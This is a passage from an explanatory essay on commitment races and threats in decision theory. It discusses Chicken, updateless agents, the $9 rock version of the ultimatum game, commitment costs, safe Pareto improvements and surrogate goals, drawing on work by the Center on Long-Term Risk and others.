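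Gibbard thinks the rule rests on confusing two thoughts. A driver who believes that her opponent reasons well can sensibly think, "If I am going to drive straight, he expects me to." But she can't infer that if she were to drive straight, he would have expected it and would swerve. Functional decision theorists would accept the second thought when the opponent has an accurate model of her. But if he is also a functional decision theorist and thinks the same about her, both act as if they had moved first.

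Even two very good predictors can't be counted on to sort this out between them. Gibbard shows why with two robots that play ampeh, a jumping game from Ghana. One robot tries to land on the same foot as the other, and the other tries to avoid a match. Each can read the other's program, but they can't both predict each other in time, because then the first would always match and the second would always avoid a match. In Chicken, by contrast, both drivers can correctly predict that one will swerve, but good prediction alone doesn't determine which one.

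### Agents that decide from their starting beliefs

An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best given its starting beliefs, instead of the act that looks best after it has learned more. Such agents were supposed to avoid the need to race to commit first, because they can refuse a threat without having promised to beforehand.

But two updateless agents can still clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda on making conflicts less harmful cites Martín Soto for the worry that agents will avoid using detailed information about each other, in case using it lets somebody exploit them. In Chicken, if a driver's choice depends on what the other driver does, the other driver can influence it. A driver whose prior gives a high chance that others will yield may therefore decide to drive straight whatever it later learns. If both drivers do this, they crash, although each has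 followed the policy that looked best to it. As DiGiovanni puts it, two agents that ignore each other's demands are basically back to playing simultaneous Chicken.

Defenders of updatelessness reply that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information. It can learn that the other driver has no wheel and still do what its earlier self would have wanted. This is true, but the earlier self had to decide which facts should change its behaviour. Letting more facts do so would avoid more crashes but give others more ways to exploit the agent. Soto argues that no rule strikes the right balance for every prior. The agent also cannot learn everything and then choose which facts to use, because everything it has learned would influence that choice.

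Greater intelligence may not solve the problem either. A Go player who improves finds it easier to beat a given person, but no easier to beat a copy of itself. Likewise, as agents get better at finding ways to cooperate, they may also get better at taking a little more than their share. It is an open question which ability grows faster, so this argument doesn't show that clever agents will usually crash.

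### The rock that asks for $9

An argument from online discussion tries to show that neither refusing nor yielding is the best policy in every game. It uses a symmetrical version of the ultimatum game, in which both players name a whole number of dollars. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, each player gets what they named. Otherwise both get nothing.

Suppose a logical decision theorist plays against a rock with "$9" painted on it. The rock will not change its number, and nobody painted it to influence her, so she names $1 and the rock gets $9. If she plays against another logical decision theorist, neither has an advantage, so each can average at most $5. The rock therefore gets more when playing against her than another logical decision theorist would on average.

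According to the argument, the obvious response of becoming a rock fails because she cares about the rock's origin. If someone turns himself into a $9 rock because she gives way to rocks, or builds a robot that always names $9, she will refuse. She gives the $9 only to a natural rock, and nobody can become one by choice.

The general argument covers any player, whatever decision theory they follow:

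1. Suppose the player always names $1 against a $9 rock. In a game against a copy of that player, the player averages at most $5 and the rock gets $9, so the rock does better.
2. Suppose the player sometimes names more than $1 against a $9 rock. Then the player averages less than $1 against it. A rock with "$1" painted on it always gets $1, so it does better.

One reply is that a game which pays natural rocks but not manufactured ones isn't a fair test of decision theories, because it rewards players for how they came about as well as for what they choose. Such a game can be designed to make any theory lose, for instance by giving $100 to everyone who has never followed it. The argument's author answered that playing against someone who reasons as you do is an ordinary problem. If logical decision theorists make it unfair by asking about origins, the author suggested, they should be excluded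 from the class of fair players. The author compared defenders who don't exclude them to people who hold a race for tortoises and then complain that a hare would win.

The reply about fairness works only against the first step, and only if the player treats natural and manufactured rocks differently. The game in the second step is perfectly fair, because the payoffs depend entirely on the numbers the players name. Yet a player who can't tell the two sorts of rock apart, and so sometimes refuses both, does worse in it than a $1 rock. Samin's probabilistic policy, for example, earns only about 55 cents on average against a $9 rock.

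The argument shows that no player wins every game, but this is a weak objection to refusing, because we can choose a policy only for the mixture of opponents we expect to meet. Suppose a player can't tell natural $9 rocks from people who would turn into rocks if it paid. If she always gives way, the people all turn into rocks and she gets $1 every time. If she always refuses, she gets nothing from natural rocks and $5 from everyone else. Refusing is better unless natural rocks make up more than 80 percent of her opponents. In Chicken, the corresponding limit was only about 3 percent.

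### What might break the symmetry

Refusers and committers are equally able to fix their policies, so the outcome may depend on something else that favours one side. The simplest example is a penalty for committing. Suppose removing the steering wheel lowers a driver's payoff by 1. Removing it is then worthwhile only if the chance that the other driver swerves is above 103/105, or about 98.1 percent, so the two drivers who were each 98 percent sure would both keep their wheels. If the penalty is more than 3, removing the wheel isn't worthwhile even against someone who always swerves.

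The same loss of payoff can deter refusers. A target that would lose more than 3 by binding itself to refuse would do better to swerve. The loss helps the target only if refusing reduces payoff less than removing a wheel does. Logical decision theorists think it does, because they can refuse without binding themselves. But a committer that follows the same theory could also avoid the loss by keeping its wheel, if the target believed that the committer would never turn.

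Targets can also deter committers by cooperating. If other drivers fine anyone who throws out a wheel, and the fine is more than 3, no target has to risk a crash. In a later discussion of commitment races, one participant argued that threats are worthwhile only if most opponents give in. Among agents with strong defences against exploitation, a bully would waste resources and might provoke everyone else to gang up on it. Faville says cooperation between targets could favour refusal, but warns that other factors could favour threats. For example, a committer may find it worthwhile to crash into a few refusers if this keeps onlookers giving in.

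Repeated dealings can make fair demands stable without an outside enforcer. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) models two players who can pay to commit themselves to a share of some surplus. If their demands are incompatible, both get nothing for that period. When they bargain only once, any commitment they make is to the whole surplus. The same is true when they bargain repeatedly, if past agreements don't affect the status quo for later bargaining.

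When past agreements do become the status quo, there are equilibria in which patient players with small commitment costs make fair demands in almost every period. This result is more hopeful than most of the arguments about single encounters, but it doesn't show that players will find such an equilibrium, and it doesn't apply to two drivers who meet once.

A shared idea of fairness would also help, because two people who insist on the same split have nothing to fight over. DiGiovanni notes that evolution tends to favour a taste for symmetrical divisions. But agents that didn't evolve alongside us may not have this taste, and the $10 example with the $6 limit shows that even people who want to be fair can disagree.

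### Making failed threats less harmful

The Center on Long-Term Risk asks in its agenda what agents can do if they never agree on a fair split. It describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource before either can check what the other has done. Letting them withdraw incompatible demands may not help. If one system sees that the other will back down, it has a reason to demand more, so both may prefer commitments they can't withdraw. Another proposal gives everyone a waiting period before commitments become binding, but its author admits that this could start new races.

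The agenda instead proposes safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. For instance, two sides might agree that if their talks fail, they will accept the result of a simulated war rather than fight a real one.

In Chicken, the drivers could pad their cars so that a crash gives each of them −10 instead of −100. The two drivers who were each 98 percent sure would then lose much less. But the padding also makes throwing out the wheel the better choice whenever the other driver yields more than 80 percent of the time, compared with 97.1 percent before. A driver who expects an 85 percent chance of yielding would have kept the wheel without padding, but now averages 2.75 by throwing it out. The padding reliably helps only if drivers still keep their wheels whenever they would have kept them without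 it.

The agenda therefore looks for agreements under which agents bargain as if conflict were as damaging as before. One condition it considers is that an agent must make the same demands as if the other side had not taken part. A stricter condition is that the agent must make the same demands as if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part. An agent that expects most others to join could meet the first condition but fail the second by demanding 60 percent from everyone, when it would otherwise have demanded 50.

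Another method is to give the threatener something harmless to threaten. An agent can design its successor to care about a new outcome, called a surrogate goal, slightly more than about the agent's original goal. A threatener then does better to threaten the new outcome, and carrying out that threat doesn't harm the original goal. For this to work, the successor must give in as often as the agent would have. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, the method therefore doesn't stop people from losing resources to extortion. Such methods make a failed threat less harmful, but when a threat succeeds, the committer still gets 5 and the target still gets −1.

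### How much of this is formal

Game theorists have precise models of commitments. Besides Renou's model of unconditional commitments, *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* describes one by Kalai and colleagues (2010), in which a player's commitment can depend on the other players' commitments. Kalai and colleagues' model requires players to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical.

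Conditional commitments can secure cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but DiGiovanni points out that Chicken is harder, because in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma both players want to reach the same outcome and need only a way to trust each other. In Chicken, they want different outcomes, and being able to make conditional commitments doesn't determine whose preferred outcome they should aim for.

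In work on safe Pareto improvements, DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) also proved that, under certain assumptions, each agent individually prefers an agreement that leaves nobody worse off than if they had fully conceded to the other side. In Chicken, such an agreement would replace the crash payoff of −100 with at least −1. But if drivers exploited the softer outcome, throwing out the wheel could become worthwhile even if the other driver's chance of yielding were only just above 50 percent. The proof relies on assumptions that prevent such exploitation.

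The result assumes that agents commit independently of each other, so it doesn't yet cover a race in which one side moves first and the other sees it. According to the agenda, unpublished work suggests that the main argument may hold without this assumption. The result also assumes that agents can check how the other side would have responded to commitments nobody made, and that they don't expect those who stay out of the agreement to punish those who join. The agenda lists these assumptions as questions for further research, and adds that one of the paper's algorithms needs revision because it encourages exploitation. Agents might also insist on different improvements, which would create another bargaining problem.

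Logical decision theory is less developed. In the discussion of Samin's post, one participant asked for a version from which these recommendations could be derived mathematically, and another recalled Yudkowsky calling this an open problem. One attempt to model updateless agents that keep learning left open which information they should act on. The claim that refusal and extortion are symmetrical is also mostly an informal argument, and Kokotajlo introduced the account of commitment races as "Strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held."

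None of these formal models identifies which of two conflicting commitments is the threat. One participant in the discussion of whether refusal is a threat proposed that, in simple cases, a threat is an attempt to get more than the best that well-coordinated rational agents could get, by making sure that others get less. By this criterion, insisting on $9 out of $10 is a threat, but insisting on half is not. The participant added that the distinction may not ultimately make mathematical sense.
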